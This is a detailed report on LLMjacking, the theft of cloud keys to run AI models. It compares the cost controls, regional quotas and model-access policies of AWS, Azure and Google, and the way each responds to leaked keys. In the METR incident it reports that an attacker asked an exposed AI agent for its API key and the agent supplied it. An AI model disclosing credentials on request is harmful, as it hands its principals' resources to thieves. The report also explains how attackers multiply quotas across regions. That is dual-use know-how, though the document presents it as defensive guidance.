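An optional control called "Pause top cost drivers" acts about four days before a project would reach its limit, so it is little use if a thief can reach the limit in an hour. For Bedrock, the only step AWS describes is deleting reserved capacity, along with any custom model the customer has trained on it. AWS does not describe pausing ordinary pay-per-token calls, which are what thieves mostly make.

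#### Building a cap for Bedrock users

Bedrock has no built-in per-user spending cap, according to AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*. Since April 2026, AWS has been able to report Bedrock costs by user or role (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role*, 2026). The re:Post guide uses this data to deny access to anyone who exceeds a spending cap. One version uses billing records, costs about $3.50 a month and runs about an hour behind. In the earlier example, it would block access when the bill reached about $1,500. Another version reads Bedrock's logs in near real time and costs about $15.50 a month.

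The price is low, but a customer has to know about the problem, build the system and keep it working. Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, built its own version, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale*. Bedrock Projects, another recent addition, shows customers which workloads cost the most, but The AI Report's *Amazon Bedrock Projects Introduces Cost Management Tools for AI Workloads* presents it as a way to track costs, not to cap them.

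### A cap that rises with the theft

The Gemini API has the only cap in the table that applies to most paying customers by default. Google's *Billing* guide sets out three paid tiers. A Tier 1 account can spend $250 a month. It moves to Tier 2, with a cap of $2,000, once it has paid Google $100 and three days have passed since its first payment. After $1,000 in payments and 30 days, it reaches Tier 3, where the cap ranges from $20,000 to $100,000 or more.

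Each cap is higher than the amount a customer must pay to move up from that tier. If an account is more than 30 days old and Google collects payment along the way, a thief's spending could therefore trigger both upgrades before reaching either cap. Google says upgrades usually take effect within ten minutes.

Davies's account was in Tier 2 when the attack began, and Google moved it to Tier 3 during the attack without telling Davies.

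An old account might start in the top tier, because Google counts payments for all its cloud products. A company that pays $50 a month for Google Maps will have paid $1,000 after 20 months, even if it has never used Gemini. Rod Danan's company, Prentus, had never paid more than $50 a month when Google charged it $3,000 in March 2026. Google charged another $5,000 five minutes later, and the total reached $10,138 (Johnson, 2026, *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*). Danan said spending caps had been in place. Google reimbursed him after the story appeared but said it would keep raising limits automatically.

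Like low starting quotas, tier caps mainly restrict new accounts, which cannot pass $2,000 a month in their first 30 days.

#### Project caps and prepaid credit

Customers can set a fixed spending limit for each project. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) explains that the limit stays the same until the customer changes it, even if the account moves up a tier. Usage stops about ten minutes after the limit is reached, and the customer pays for any usage during that delay. If Davies had set a A$10 project limit, the loss would probably have been A$10 plus the spending during the delay.

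Prepayment can limit losses without a separate cap. Google made it the default for new Gemini API users in March 2026 and is moving existing developer accounts to it. The customer buys between $10 and $5,000 of credit, and every key on the billing account stops working when the balance reaches zero. If the balance is $50, a thief with a stolen key can spend $50 and perhaps a little more before the keys stop working.

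Google recommends auto-reload, which prevents interruptions by buying more credit when the balance runs low. Auto-reload removes most of the protection that prepayment provides unless the customer also sets a monthly limit on those purchases. Customers that Google bills by invoice, typically large companies, cannot use prepayment or the Gemini API's spending caps, even though Sugue reports that Mandiant advises organizations to set spending caps.

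In June 2026, Google added a section on spend-based rate limits to the Gemini API's documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). These limits depend on an account's billing history, and the API returns an error when the account exceeds them. They could slow a thief during the minutes before a cap takes effect, though an account with a long history might again have less protection.

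### How METR lost $600,000 in credits

METR (2026) explained in August how its key, worth about $600,000 in model access, was stolen. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal virtual machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had written the application largely with AI, and it was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw silently disabled the login and left the application open to the internet for several days. The attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent provided.

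Neither METR nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* names the model developer, which had given METR the credits for free. The virtual machine ran on Amazon's cloud, but the models may not have run on Bedrock.

METR's heavy normal use helped hide the theft for three weeks. Its staff were also used to spurious rate-limit errors, and not all of them could see on their dashboard which requests had hit a limit. No surprising bill arrived, and METR could not have set a spending limit on that kind of key at the time.

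A $50,000 monthly cap on the key would have ended the theft in less than two days at its average rate of about $28,600 a day. If the three weeks ran into a second month and the cap reset automatically, the thief could have taken another $50,000, but the cap would still have prevented five-sixths of the loss.

The cap would have needed to count free usage, because METR owed nothing. Google Cloud's caps do this, since they ignore credits when estimating spending. METR's cap would also have needed to apply to the individual key. A cap on its entire account would have had to allow for large evaluations, and a thief could have spent much of that allowance. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can and started monitoring the keys for unusual use.

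### Why providers do not cut customers off by default

A hard stop on spending can shut down a working service, such as an online shop's assistant during a surge in use. AWS calls reaching a spend limit "a disruptive experience" and says its limits are designed for experiments, learning and testing. Nambi similarly suggests starting with test and development projects.

A spending cap also lets an attacker cause an outage. Someone with a stolen key can already use up the rate quota, but the quota resets a minute later. If they use up the spending cap, the victim's own applications are blocked until an employee lifts the cap or the month ends.

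Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, reports that Railway, a company that hosts other developers' applications, had a major outage in 2026 after Google suspended its account. Railway said the suspension was a mistake. AWS's project limit would be similarly drastic for a company that ran everything in one project, although Google's suspension was not a spending cap.

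Even a small cap can interrupt a legitimate customer's service. In *Gemini API billing account is stuck on Paid Tier 1*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer complains that Google paused their service at the $250 cap. The customer had used about $246 of Gemini, well over the $100 needed for the next tier, but had paid with startup credits and asked whether those counted. In Davies's case, an attacker's spending had moved the account up a tier.

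#### Would a narrower cap avoid the outage?

The argument that caps cause outages is strongest against caps that stop everything. Suppose the insurance company runs its claims summarizer and a customer chatbot in the same project, and a thief steals the summarizer's key. Google Cloud's cap would stop both applications, while a cap on the stolen key would stop only the summarizer. A cap on each model might keep both running if the thief used an expensive model that neither application needed, but the thief could then switch to the cheaper model they use.

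Google does not offer per-key caps for the Gemini API, and Google Cloud caps cannot be set for a single model. A customer could get much the same result as a per-key cap by giving each application its own project with a separate cap.

AWS already has a narrower limit on Amazon Braket, its quantum computing service. Customers can set a spending limit for each quantum device, and AWS checks each task before it runs and refuses any that would exceed the limit. Language model requests are harder to price in advance because nobody knows how long the reply will be. But Bedrock already reserves quota for the longest reply a request allows, and it could in principle multiply the reserved tokens by their price and check the result against a dollar limit at the same time. This would avoid the billing delay, but it would also refuse some requests that would have stayed within the limit.

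Providers could also set a default cap far above a customer's normal spending. AWS already estimates likely spending to stop customers from setting limits too low, so it could use the same estimate to suggest a high one. The Mexican company that lost $82,314 in 48 hours normally spent $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. A cap of $1,800, ten times its normal monthly spending, would have limited the bill to about $2,100 if it took effect ten minutes late.

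Some growing businesses would hit such a cap too. On Google Cloud, lifting a cap takes a few clicks, but someone has to notice the block first, and service can then take up to an hour to return fully. Businesses that could not accept that risk could turn the cap off in advance. After the theft, one of the Mexican company's developers asked for a similar cap on each API and a temporary freeze on extreme spending until someone had reviewed it.

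## Region availability and cross-region inference

A region is a group of data centers in one area, such as AWS's *us-east-1* in Virginia. Budgets and spending caps add up usage from every region, but rate quotas usually don't, so a thief who reaches a model's quota in one region may be able to continue in another.

Regions also differ in which models they offer. In March 2026, Google Cloud listed ten European regions for its own models but only two, Belgium and the Netherlands, for partner models such as Claude. A thief may therefore have to use a region where the victim has never run anything.

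The victim may not be watching that region. AWS logs each call in the region the caller sends it to, so a company that checks only its Virginia logs could miss a thief calling Bedrock in Sydney until the bill arrives. Thieves do try several regions. For example, the key-testing script that McCloskey examined tried Claude in one region after another.

### How quotas multiply

In Microsoft's example, each subscription has a separate GPT-4.1 Global Standard quota of 5 million TPM and 5,000 RPM in every region that offers that combination. The table shows what a thief could spend by using several regions at once, at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens.

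| Regions used | Total TPM | Total RPM | Cost per minute | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 5,000 | $10 | $14,400 |
| 4 | 20 million | 20,000 | $40 | $57,600 |
| 10 | 50 million | 50,000 | $100 | $144,000 |

With ten regions, the daily cost is higher than the $100,000 that Mandiant reported in its worst cases. Many customers have smaller quotas. In Tier 1, the lowest paid tier, GPT-4.1 has a quota of 1 million TPM per region, so ten regions would cost $28,800 a day.

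A thief can also combine deployment types. A Tier 1 customer has 5 million TPM for GPT-4.1 mini on Global Standard, 2 million on Data Zone Standard and 6 million on Standard. In a region that offers all three, the total is 13 million.

A stolen Azure API key gives access to only one resource, in one region. To use other regions, a thief would normally need an identity that can create resources and deployments there. Such a thief could choose where to create them by using a Microsoft API that lists a model's available capacity in every region.

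Microsoft counts usage across regions only to decide when a customer's responses may slow down, which can happen above a monthly usage level set for each model. For GPT-4.1 that level is 30 billion tokens, which a thief using 50 million a minute would reach in ten hours. Response times might then more than double, which could annoy the thief's buyers, but Azure would not cut off access.

On AWS and Google Cloud, a thief may need only one stolen credential to use models in many regions. An ordinary AWS access key can call Bedrock in many regions if its permissions allow, and use the separate quota that AWS sets in each one. A short-term Bedrock key is safer because it works in only one region. On Google Cloud, a service account can call a model through any region that offers it, unless the customer has blocked that region.

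### Which regions are open from the start

AWS turns on every region it launched before March 20, 2019, and customers cannot turn these regions off. Newer regions are opt-in and stay off until someone enables them for the account. Until then, AWS does not copy the account's identities to the region, so a stolen key should not work there.

A thief with the *account:EnableRegion* permission can enable an opt-in region. An identity with full administrator rights would normally have this permission, but a key that can only call models would not.

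Azure generally has no equivalent switch. Customers can create resources in most public regions straight away, although Microsoft restricts a few. A company can limit this with the built-in Azure Policy rule "Allowed locations", which blocks new resources outside the company's chosen regions. The rule would stop a thief from spreading deployments across ten regions, provided the stolen identity could not change it.

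#### Google's location rule does not cover model calls

Google Cloud also leaves regions open by default. Its Organization Policy includes a "resource locations" rule that restricts where people can create resources. The rule does not block calls to Gemini in Iowa, even if a company permits only European locations.

Google Cloud's *Services that support restricting resource locations* explains that the rule does not apply to models in Model Garden, because they are not the customer's resources. For the platform's other resources, Google enforces the rule only in Agent Studio, its web interface, and not for requests from programs, which is how thieves usually call models.

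A different rule does cover these calls. Google Cloud's *Restrict endpoint usage* describes how administrators can block requests to particular web addresses. Vertex AI has a global address, *aiplatform.googleapis.com*, and Google lists 38 regional ones. Administrators can block any of them, but any address they leave off the blocklist stays open.

If the insurance company used Gemini only in Paris, it would have to block the other 37 regional addresses and the global one, then look up and block any multi-region addresses. If Google later opened a new region, the company would have to block its address too.

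### Bedrock subscriptions and forms in other regions

On Bedrock, subscribing to a model in one region makes it available in every region that offers it. AWS says this applies even if a policy denies the user permission to subscribe in the other regions. If a data scientist has tried Claude in Virginia, a thief with a suitable key can call it in Tokyo without subscribing again.

Anthropic's use-case form covers all of an account's commercial regions except opt-in ones, where someone must submit it again. This is a small obstacle, because an attacker who can enable a region can probably submit the form as well.

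### Where a request enters and where it runs

All three platforms can accept a request in one region and process it in another. They offer this cross-region inference mainly to avoid refusing requests when one region is busy. To calculate a possible loss, a company needs to know which quota each request uses, and that quota often does not depend on where the model runs.

| Option | Where the request enters | Where the platform processes it | Quota used |
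|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, geographic | A source region | Regions in the same geography, such as the US or EU | The source region's cross-region quota |
| Bedrock, global | A source region | Any commercial AWS region | A separate global quota, which the customer manages in the source region |
| Azure, Data Zone Standard | The resource's address | Data centers in a zone that Microsoft defines | The Data Zone quota for the resource's region |
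| Azure, Global Standard | The resource's address | Data centers worldwide | The Global Standard quota for the resource's region |
| Vertex AI, global endpoint | One global address | Any region with capacity | For Claude, a separate global quota; most Gemini models have no fixed quota |

#### Bedrock's inference profiles

On Bedrock, the caller chooses cross-region inference by naming an inference profile instead of a model. The profile's name starts with a prefix such as *us*, *eu* or *global*. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a request sent to Virginia through the US profile for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may run in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon.

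AWS introduced global inference profiles in September 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025). AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* lists five source regions for that model and 32 for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. It also warns that AWS may send requests to opt-in regions that the customer has never enabled. Leaving a region disabled prevents someone with stolen credentials from sending requests to it directly, but AWS can still process their requests there.

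Single-region, geographic and global calls have separate quotas, so a thief may have three quotas for the same model from the Virginia region alone. It is less clear whether using the global profile from several source regions adds more quota. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* refers to "a global limit" but tells customers to manage the quota in the source region. A cautious company should assume that each source region adds a quota.

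Global profiles have two advantages for the victim. They cost about 10% less than geographic profiles, and AWS keeps the logs in the source region even when it processes the request on another continent. A company that monitors its source regions should therefore see all of this traffic.

#### Google's global endpoint

*The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic's Claude on Vertex AI* (Yao and Pareek, 2025) recommends the global endpoint for most traffic that does not have to stay in a particular location. The endpoint's Claude quota is separate from the regional quotas, so a thief who has used up a region's quota can switch to the global endpoint and continue. Google Cloud says customers cannot control or know which region processes a request sent to the global endpoint.

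Google also offers multi-region endpoints, which it describes as a "middle ground" because they move traffic between regions within a single geography. Even a regional endpoint may process requests outside its region. For example, Google Cloud promises only that requests to its Iowa region stay within the United States.

### Rules that block unused regions

Many companies use a service control policy (SCP) to block AWS regions they don't need. This is a sensible defense against LLMjacking, because each blocked region removes a set of quotas that an attacker could use. But it can also break cross-region inference, because AWS checks the policy against both the region that receives a request and the regions where the request might run.

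With a geographic profile, AWS refuses a request if even one possible destination is blocked. AWS's *Implementing cross-region inference with Amazon Bedrock while maintaining your landing zone structure* shows an example with Amazon's Nova Pro. The caller used the EU profile, and AWS refused the request because the company's SCP blocked Paris, one of the possible destinations.

#### Allowing a geographic profile

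AWS advises customers to allow every destination region in a cross-region inference profile. For the US profile called from Virginia, that means allowing Ohio and Oregon too. But someone with stolen credentials could then send requests directly to those regions and use their quotas.

In the earlier example, the model had a quota of 5 million TPM and a maximum cost of $5 a minute. If the company opened two more regions with the same quota to keep one application working, its possible loss would triple to $15 a minute, or $21,600 a day.

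An identity policy can prevent most of this. AWS's sample policy allows an application to use Claude in all three regions, but only when the request comes through the US profile in Virginia. Someone who stole that application's credential could not call the model directly in Oregon. The sample does not restrict other identities, so a stolen administrator's key might still work there.

#### Allowing or blocking global profiles

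Global profiles need different treatment because AWS does not check each possible destination. It makes three checks:

1. May the caller use this inference profile in the source region?
2. May the caller use the model in the source region?
3. May the caller use the model globally? For this check, AWS records the requested region as "unspecified".

A rule that permits only Virginia and Ohio blocks the request at the third check because "unspecified" is not on its list, and a company using that rule may wonder why its application has stopped working. A rule that blocks Tokyo by name lets the request through. AWS may then process it in Tokyo, and the company may not realize that its rule has a gap.

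AWS suggests two ways to allow global profiles while blocking unused regions. The simpler one is to add "unspecified" to the list of permitted regions. But if the rule covers every AWS service, as AWS's example does, this also permits "unspecified" requests to other services.

The narrower option is to exempt requests that come through an approved inference profile. AWS includes the profile's identifier in the second and third checks but not the first, so the exemption does not help a caller who starts in a blocked region. The application can use machines around the world, but a thief can send requests only through the regions the company has approved. This is probably the better choice for a company worried about stolen keys, because it limits the number of quotas a thief can use.

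Companies that don't want global processing can deny requests that combine "unspecified" with a global profile. AWS provides a sample SCP for this.

#### Azure and Google

On Azure, the "Allowed locations" rule checks where the resource is, so it should not block global deployments. A Global Standard deployment on a resource in a permitted region can still send requests elsewhere for processing. A company that needs processing to stay local must also restrict the deployment type.

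Google's endpoint rule can break an application that uses the global endpoint. Google Cloud recommends testing the rule first in "dry-run mode", which logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. If an application needs the global endpoint, the company can leave it open and block the regional ones. A thief could then use the global quota for Claude but not the regional quotas.

### Where a model runs and who may use it

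Region settings control where requests enter and where models run, but not who may become a customer. A provider can refuse to sell to people in a country under sanctions, but someone there may still reach the model through a stolen account in another country.

In September 2024, Sysdig reported that a Russian user was sending prompts to Claude on Bedrock with stolen AWS credentials. Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the restrictions also affected people with no connection to the government.

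The user wanted help with a university project to build a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Sysdig identified a university in Russia from names in the prompt. It saw many other prompts in Russian but singled this one out because language alone doesn't show where a person is.

Sysdig believes the user sent prompts to Claude through a bot hosted outside Russia. AWS would then have seen a valid key from a permitted customer and a connection from a permitted country. Blocking unused regions would not have stopped the user if the bot sent its requests to a region the victim already used.

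A stolen account gives such a user access they cannot legally buy at any price. Sysdig says the buyers of stolen access include people in sanctioned countries and people whom AI services have banned. Lower model prices would do little to reduce demand from either group.

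## Policies that deny model use, set by the customer or by the provider after a leak

Blocking unused regions reduces the number of quotas a thief can use, but it leaves every model in the remaining regions available. A company can use an organization policy to deny access to the models themselves. On AWS, such a policy can stop even a thief who has taken over an account administrator's identity. Providers also impose their own restrictions when they find a customer's credential in public.

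### How an organization policy overrides an administrator

An AWS organization is a group of accounts. One of them, the management account, sets rules for the others, which AWS calls member accounts. A service control policy (SCP) limits what anyone in a member account can do. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an SCP never grants a permission. It can only restrict the permissions that users get from policies inside their account:

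**What a user can do = what the account's own policies allow, minus anything blocked at any level above the account**

Suppose the company that runs its chatbot on Gemma 3 4B attaches an SCP that denies Claude. A thief then steals an administrator's key that allows every action on every resource in the account. The thief's calls to Claude still fail. The thief can create a new user with full permissions, but the SCP applies to that user too. It also applies to the member account's root user, the login that comes with every AWS account and has full access by default.

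SCPs are available only to organizations that have turned on all of AWS's organization features, so a company that uses an organization only to combine its bills can't use them. If a startup with a single account creates an organization from that account, it becomes the management account, which SCPs do not restrict. The startup would have to run its application in a second account to benefit from an SCP.

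### No restrictions until the customer writes them

AWS attaches a service control policy (SCP) called *FullAWSAccess*, which permits everything, to new organizations. According to AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs*, account administrators can grant access to any service until the customer attaches an SCP that denies it. Google likewise permits all models if the customer has set no policy. Microsoft supplies a ready-made rule for approved models, but it has no effect until someone assigns it.

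AWS has made a partial exception for the new type of account that offers project spend limits, which only some customers can use so far. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* lists SCPs that AWS writes for these accounts. One blocks nearly all services outside a few regions but exempts calls to Bedrock models. A stolen credential could therefore call models in regions where it could do almost nothing else.

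When a project nears its spend limit, AWS applies another SCP that denies model calls on both Bedrock endpoints. Unlike the steps that AWS describes under "Pause top cost drivers", this policy stops ordinary pay-per-token calls.

### Model policies on the three platforms

The three providers' policies differ most in when they take effect and who can undo them.

| | SCP on AWS | Azure Policy | Google's *vertexai.allowedModels* |
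|---|---|---|---|
| What it can block | Calls to a model | Creating or updating a deployment | Calling, deploying or tuning a model |
| Effect on a stolen credential that can only call models | Blocks the denied models | None, if the deployment already exists | Blocks the denied models |
| Whole model families | Yes, with a wildcard | The customer lists approved models and publishers | No, the customer must list each model |
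| Who could undo it | Someone with control of the organization's policies | An owner at the level where the company assigned it | Someone who can set a policy that overrides the parent |

#### Azure checks the deployment, not the call

The retailer from the earlier Azure example could assign the built-in rule and approve only GPT-4.1 nano. A thief with an engineer's login could then not deploy GPT-6 Astra. But if a developer had already deployed Astra, that deployment should keep working, and anyone with the resource's API key could still call it. Azure would mark it as noncompliant, typically within 24 hours, but someone would still have to delete it.

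Microsoft lists three settings for the rule: Audit, Deny and Disabled. Audit only records violations, so it would not stop a theft if a company chose it for a trial and forgot to switch to Deny. Microsoft tells customers to wait at least 15 minutes for a new assignment to take effect.

Anyone with the Owner role on a subscription can assign policies there. A thief with that role could presumably also change the list of approved models or remove the policy that enforces it. Assigning the policy to a management group, a level above the subscription, should prevent this.

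When Microsoft announced these controls in *New enterprise security and governance features in Azure AI for October 2024* (2024), Azure OpenAI customers had to write a custom policy, which is still an option. Microsoft's sample policy checks both a model's name and its version against the company's list of approved models, so approving one version does not approve the next.

#### Google lets a project override its parents

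Google's policy can apply to an organization, a folder of projects or one project, and it covers every user and service account there. The insurance company could use it to allow only the cheap Gemini model that summarizes claims. Someone who stole the summarizer's service account key could then no longer call the most expensive model.

If a folder's policy denies a model and a project's policy allows it, Google Cloud normally merges the two and the denial wins. However, a project's policy can also be set to override all the policies above it, and then the project can use the model. The insurance company should therefore not give the people who run individual projects permission to set organization policies. Otherwise, anyone who stole one of their logins could lift the restriction.

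Customers also cannot deny a whole group of models, such as everything from outside developers. They have to name each model, and a policy can hold at most 500 allowed and denied values. In a catalogue as large as Model Garden, an allowlist of three or four models is therefore much easier to maintain than a denylist.

### An allowlist and a denylist on release day

A policy can block only the models it names (a denylist) or every model except those it names (an allowlist). The table shows two short policies from AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock*, adapted to the company with the Gemma chatbot.

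| Part of the policy | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Deny | Deny |
| Action | Every Bedrock action | Every Bedrock action |
| Models | *Resource*: names that start with "anthropic." | *NotResource*: all names except those that start with "google.gemma-3-4b" |

Both policies use "Deny", because an SCP cannot grant access. *Resource* lists the models to block, and *NotResource* lists the models to leave alone. Now suppose AWS releases three models on the same day:

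| New model | With the denylist | With the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of Claude | Blocked | Blocked |
| An expensive model from a developer that is new to Bedrock | Available | Blocked |
| An updated Gemma 3 4B | Available | Available, if its name starts the same way |

A denylist does not block models added after it was written, including expensive ones. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* shows a denylist that blocks models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Meta. A company that wrote this policy in early 2025 and never updated it would not have blocked OpenAI's models when they arrived on Bedrock that August. By August 2026, a thief with the key to the company's chatbot could have called the far more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol.

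An outdated denylist mattered less before AWS retired the Model Access page, because a new model stayed off until someone requested it.

AWS's general guide to SCPs says that denylists need less maintenance than allowlists, since customers do not have to update them when AWS adds a service. For Bedrock, though, AWS says that listing every blocked model "isn't practical", because the customer would have to add each new one. Both statements are true, because an outdated denylist does not interrupt the company's applications but also does not stop thieves from using new models.

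The allowlist is clearly better for cost control, but it used to be harder to write as an SCP. When AWS explained the end of the Model Access page, it described *NotResource* as a recent addition to SCPs. Customers therefore got a simple way to write an organization-wide allowlist at about the time they lost that page.

#### Gaps in an allowlist

An allowlist can still be too broad. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* gives an example policy that permits all models from Amazon and Anthropic. If Anthropic released a Claude model at five times the usual price, this policy would permit it on the first day. A company can prevent this by listing exact model versions, but its developers must then request each upgrade.

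The list must also cover both of Bedrock's endpoints, but AWS's short examples restrict only the permissions for *bedrock-runtime*. On *bedrock-mantle*, the permission to call a model applies to a project instead of the model, so a policy has to check the model's name through the *bedrock-mantle:Model* condition.

An allowlist can also be too narrow. AWS describes its example allowlist of Amazon and Anthropic models as permitting "direct invocation", so a company that uses cross-region inference would probably have to add its inference profiles to the list. Otherwise, the policy would block the company's own application.

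SCPs can restrict credentials as well as models. One of AWS's example policies stops users from creating or using Bedrock API keys, and another stops them from creating long-term keys that last more than 30 days. The 30-day limit would not prevent theft, but a stolen key would stop working within that time.

### JINX-2401: an SCP against a stolen administrator's key

In November 2024, an SCP stopped an attacker who had an administrator's access key. *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity*, by the cloud security company Wiz, calls the attacker JINX-2401.

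Wiz was looking for known LLMjacking techniques in its customers' accounts when it noticed a user connecting through Proton VPN, which hides a person's location. The user repeatedly tried and failed to call Bedrock models, probably with a Python script, and then tried and failed to create new users and policies.

When Wiz searched other companies' accounts for the same pattern, it found a second stolen identity. This one had full administrator permissions, and the attacker got further:

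1. The attacker tried to call Bedrock models with the stolen identity. The calls failed.
2. The attacker created a new user with its own access key and a policy that permitted model calls. The policy also let the user check whether prompt logging was on.
3. The attacker gave the new user a password for the AWS console and submitted Anthropic's use-case form there.
4. The attacker tried to accept the agreements for specific models. An SCP blocked the requests.
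5. The attacker tried to call the models as the new user. The SCP blocked these calls as well.
6. The attacker created two more users and repeated the process, with the same result.

The attacker wanted Claude. Wiz lists attempts to call Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The attacker could complete only the steps that relied on permissions inside the account. An account administrator can create users, write policies and fill in forms, but none of these changes a service control policy (SCP). The attacker seems not to have understood this, since they created two more users, which could not have helped.

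The block on model calls would matter more today than the block on agreements, because denying an agreement no longer reliably prevents use of the model.

#### How far the case can be generalized

Wiz reports one campaign, in which it saw JINX-2401 in several companies' AWS accounts, but it describes a service control policy (SCP) blocking the attacker in only one of them. In the first account Wiz examined, the attacker may have failed because the compromised user lacked the permissions. In a shorter incident entry, Wiz attributes the failure of the whole campaign to "robust Service Control Policies", but its detailed report doesn't establish that.

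Wiz also does not say what the SCP contained or why the company had written it. Wiz recommends that companies that never use Bedrock deny the whole service, which they can do without inconveniencing anyone. If a company uses Claude every day, its policy has to leave Claude available to some person or application, and an attacker with administrator permissions might be able to act as that person or application. Wiz advises such companies to allow access only for specific members of the organization.

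If the stolen key had belonged to an administrator of the management account, the attacker could have called the models, because SCPs do not restrict anyone in that account. The attacker could also have disabled SCPs for the entire organization. AWS would then have detached every SCP from every account, and someone would have had to reattach them by hand. A company that relies on SCPs should run no applications in its management account and create no long-lived keys there.

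An SCP also works only if AWS enforces it. Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* describes a gap in SCP enforcement for one type of Bedrock key. AWS says the gap lasted from December 4, 2025 to January 26, 2026. It has since closed the gap and found no affected customers.

### What AWS does when it finds a leaked key

AWS scans public GitHub repositories for its customers' access keys. When it suspects that someone has exposed or stolen a key, it can attach a policy called *AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine* to the key's owner. This denies actions that thieves often take. The customer does not have to write the policy or know about it in advance.

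In August 2024, this policy did not yet deny any Bedrock actions. Permiso discovered this with the honeypot key that it had deliberately left on GitHub:

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 25 | Permiso published the key. Attackers tried it within minutes. AWS found it the same day and emailed a warning. |
| August 1 | AWS found the exposed key again and attached the quarantine policy. |
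| August 5 | One attacker's model calls rose sharply. |
| August 6 | AWS blocked the account from launching more Bedrock resources. |
| October 2 | AWS added five Bedrock actions to the quarantine policy. |

AWS imposed its block about 35 hours after the attempted calls rose into the thousands, and 42 days after the key was first misused. At $100,000 a day, the rate in Mandiant's worst cases, 35 hours would cost a victim about $146,000.

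Permiso left the key working to observe the attackers, so the 42 days are not a fair measure of how long an ordinary customer would be exposed. AWS sent its first warning on the day of the leak, and a customer who read it could have disabled the key that afternoon. The 35 hours are more informative because AWS had already identified the key as exposed and quarantined the key's owner when the heavy use began.

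#### The policy since October 2024

The October update added about 29 actions, according to Clark (2024) in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Sysdig). The five for Bedrock cover two ways of calling a model, submitting large batches of requests, accepting an agreement and enabling a model. Researchers had already reported thieves using all five. Permiso first saw a client's exposed key misused on Bedrock on February 20, 2024, more than seven months before the update.

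AWS last edited the current version, *AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3*, on March 16, 2026. It denies nearly 100 actions, including the same five for Bedrock. One of those five is the retired *PutFoundationModelEntitlement* permission.

The policy also makes it harder for a thief to gain more access within the account. It stops the quarantined identity from creating users or access keys and from changing the code of a Lambda function, which is how the attacker in Brucato and Clark's case became an administrator. It also stops that identity from detaching the policy.

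But AWS attaches the policy to one user. If the thief created a second user before the quarantine, as the attackers in the Fortinet and JINX-2401 cases did, that second user would keep its access. The policy also denies only the actions on its list, which AWS has to extend as thieves find new actions to abuse. AWS tells customers to leave the policy in place and follow the instructions in their support case.

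Quarantine can interrupt a legitimate application. AWS says the policy aims to limit fraud "while not impacting the existing resources", but since October 2024 it should stop both the thief and a legitimate chatbot from calling Bedrock with a quarantined user's key.

Clark points out that none of this helps if AWS doesn't know about the leak. A thief who copies a key from a hacked web server leaves no trace on GitHub. AWS's reply to Permiso recommended avoiding long-term keys wherever possible.

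### How quickly attackers test a leaked key

Researchers at the security company Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit and recorded every attempt to use them (Cabra, *LLMjacking in the Wild*). The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest, which is how much time a provider has to respond before someone tries a leaked key.

The attackers first checked how valuable the keys were. One asked AWS how much the account normally spent. Another checked the list of available models nine times from a web browser, which suggests a person was doing it manually. The attackers tried to generate text only after these checks, making hundreds of attempts on different models. Entro had set the keys' permissions so that none of the attempts could succeed.

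The 17 minutes measure the time to a first probe, and the bill would start growing somewhat later. Cabra does not say how many keys Entro published or whether AWS quarantined any of them, so the experiment does not show whether attackers usually use a key before AWS quarantines it. It does show that a warning email is too slow if the customer reads it the next morning. An SCP that the customer wrote in advance already applies, whether or not anyone has noticed the leak.

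### Google disables leaked keys by default

Google Cloud already had a stronger response to leaked keys when Permiso published its honeypot key. According to *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024), Google began on June 16, 2024 to disable any service account key it found in a public repository, by default for both new and existing customers. Google works with GitHub and GitLab to find the keys, and it notifies the project's owners.

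A disabled key should not work for any service, so Google does not need to keep a list of dangerous actions, but any application using the key stops completely. Customers who cannot accept this can choose the *WAIT_FOR_ABUSE* setting, which leaves an exposed key working unless someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud. A company that chose this setting in 2024 to protect an old application may have forgotten that it now applies to a service account with access to Gemini.

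The insurance company's summarizer uses a service account key on Vertex AI. For the separate Gemini API, a Google spokesperson told The Hacker News (2026) that Google had introduced measures to "detect and block leaked API keys" that try to use Gemini. Google had begun blocking such keys by December 2025, yet the $82,314 theft from the Mexican company took place on February 11 and 12, 2026. Google may never have seen that key in public, since the company reported only that someone had stolen it. Truffle Security says that Google acts quickly against leaks of the newer auth keys.

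### Microsoft flags leaked credentials but leaves blocking to the customer

Microsoft looks for leaked credentials for service principals, Azure's identities for software, and flags an identity as risky if, for example, its credentials appear in public code on GitHub. The flag alone does not stop a thief from signing in.

To block a flagged identity, the customer must set up a rule in Conditional Access, Microsoft's system for deciding who may sign in and under what conditions. According to Microsoft's *Implement security for workload identities*, these rules apply only to service principals that the customer has registered in its own directory. Microsoft says the customer also needs a paid license, Workload Identities Premium.

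Rules about risky sign-ins probably would not have helped the victims of Storm-2139, because such rules should not affect an API key that works without anyone signing in. The customer has to replace the key or switch off key access.

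## Easy access against limiting abuse

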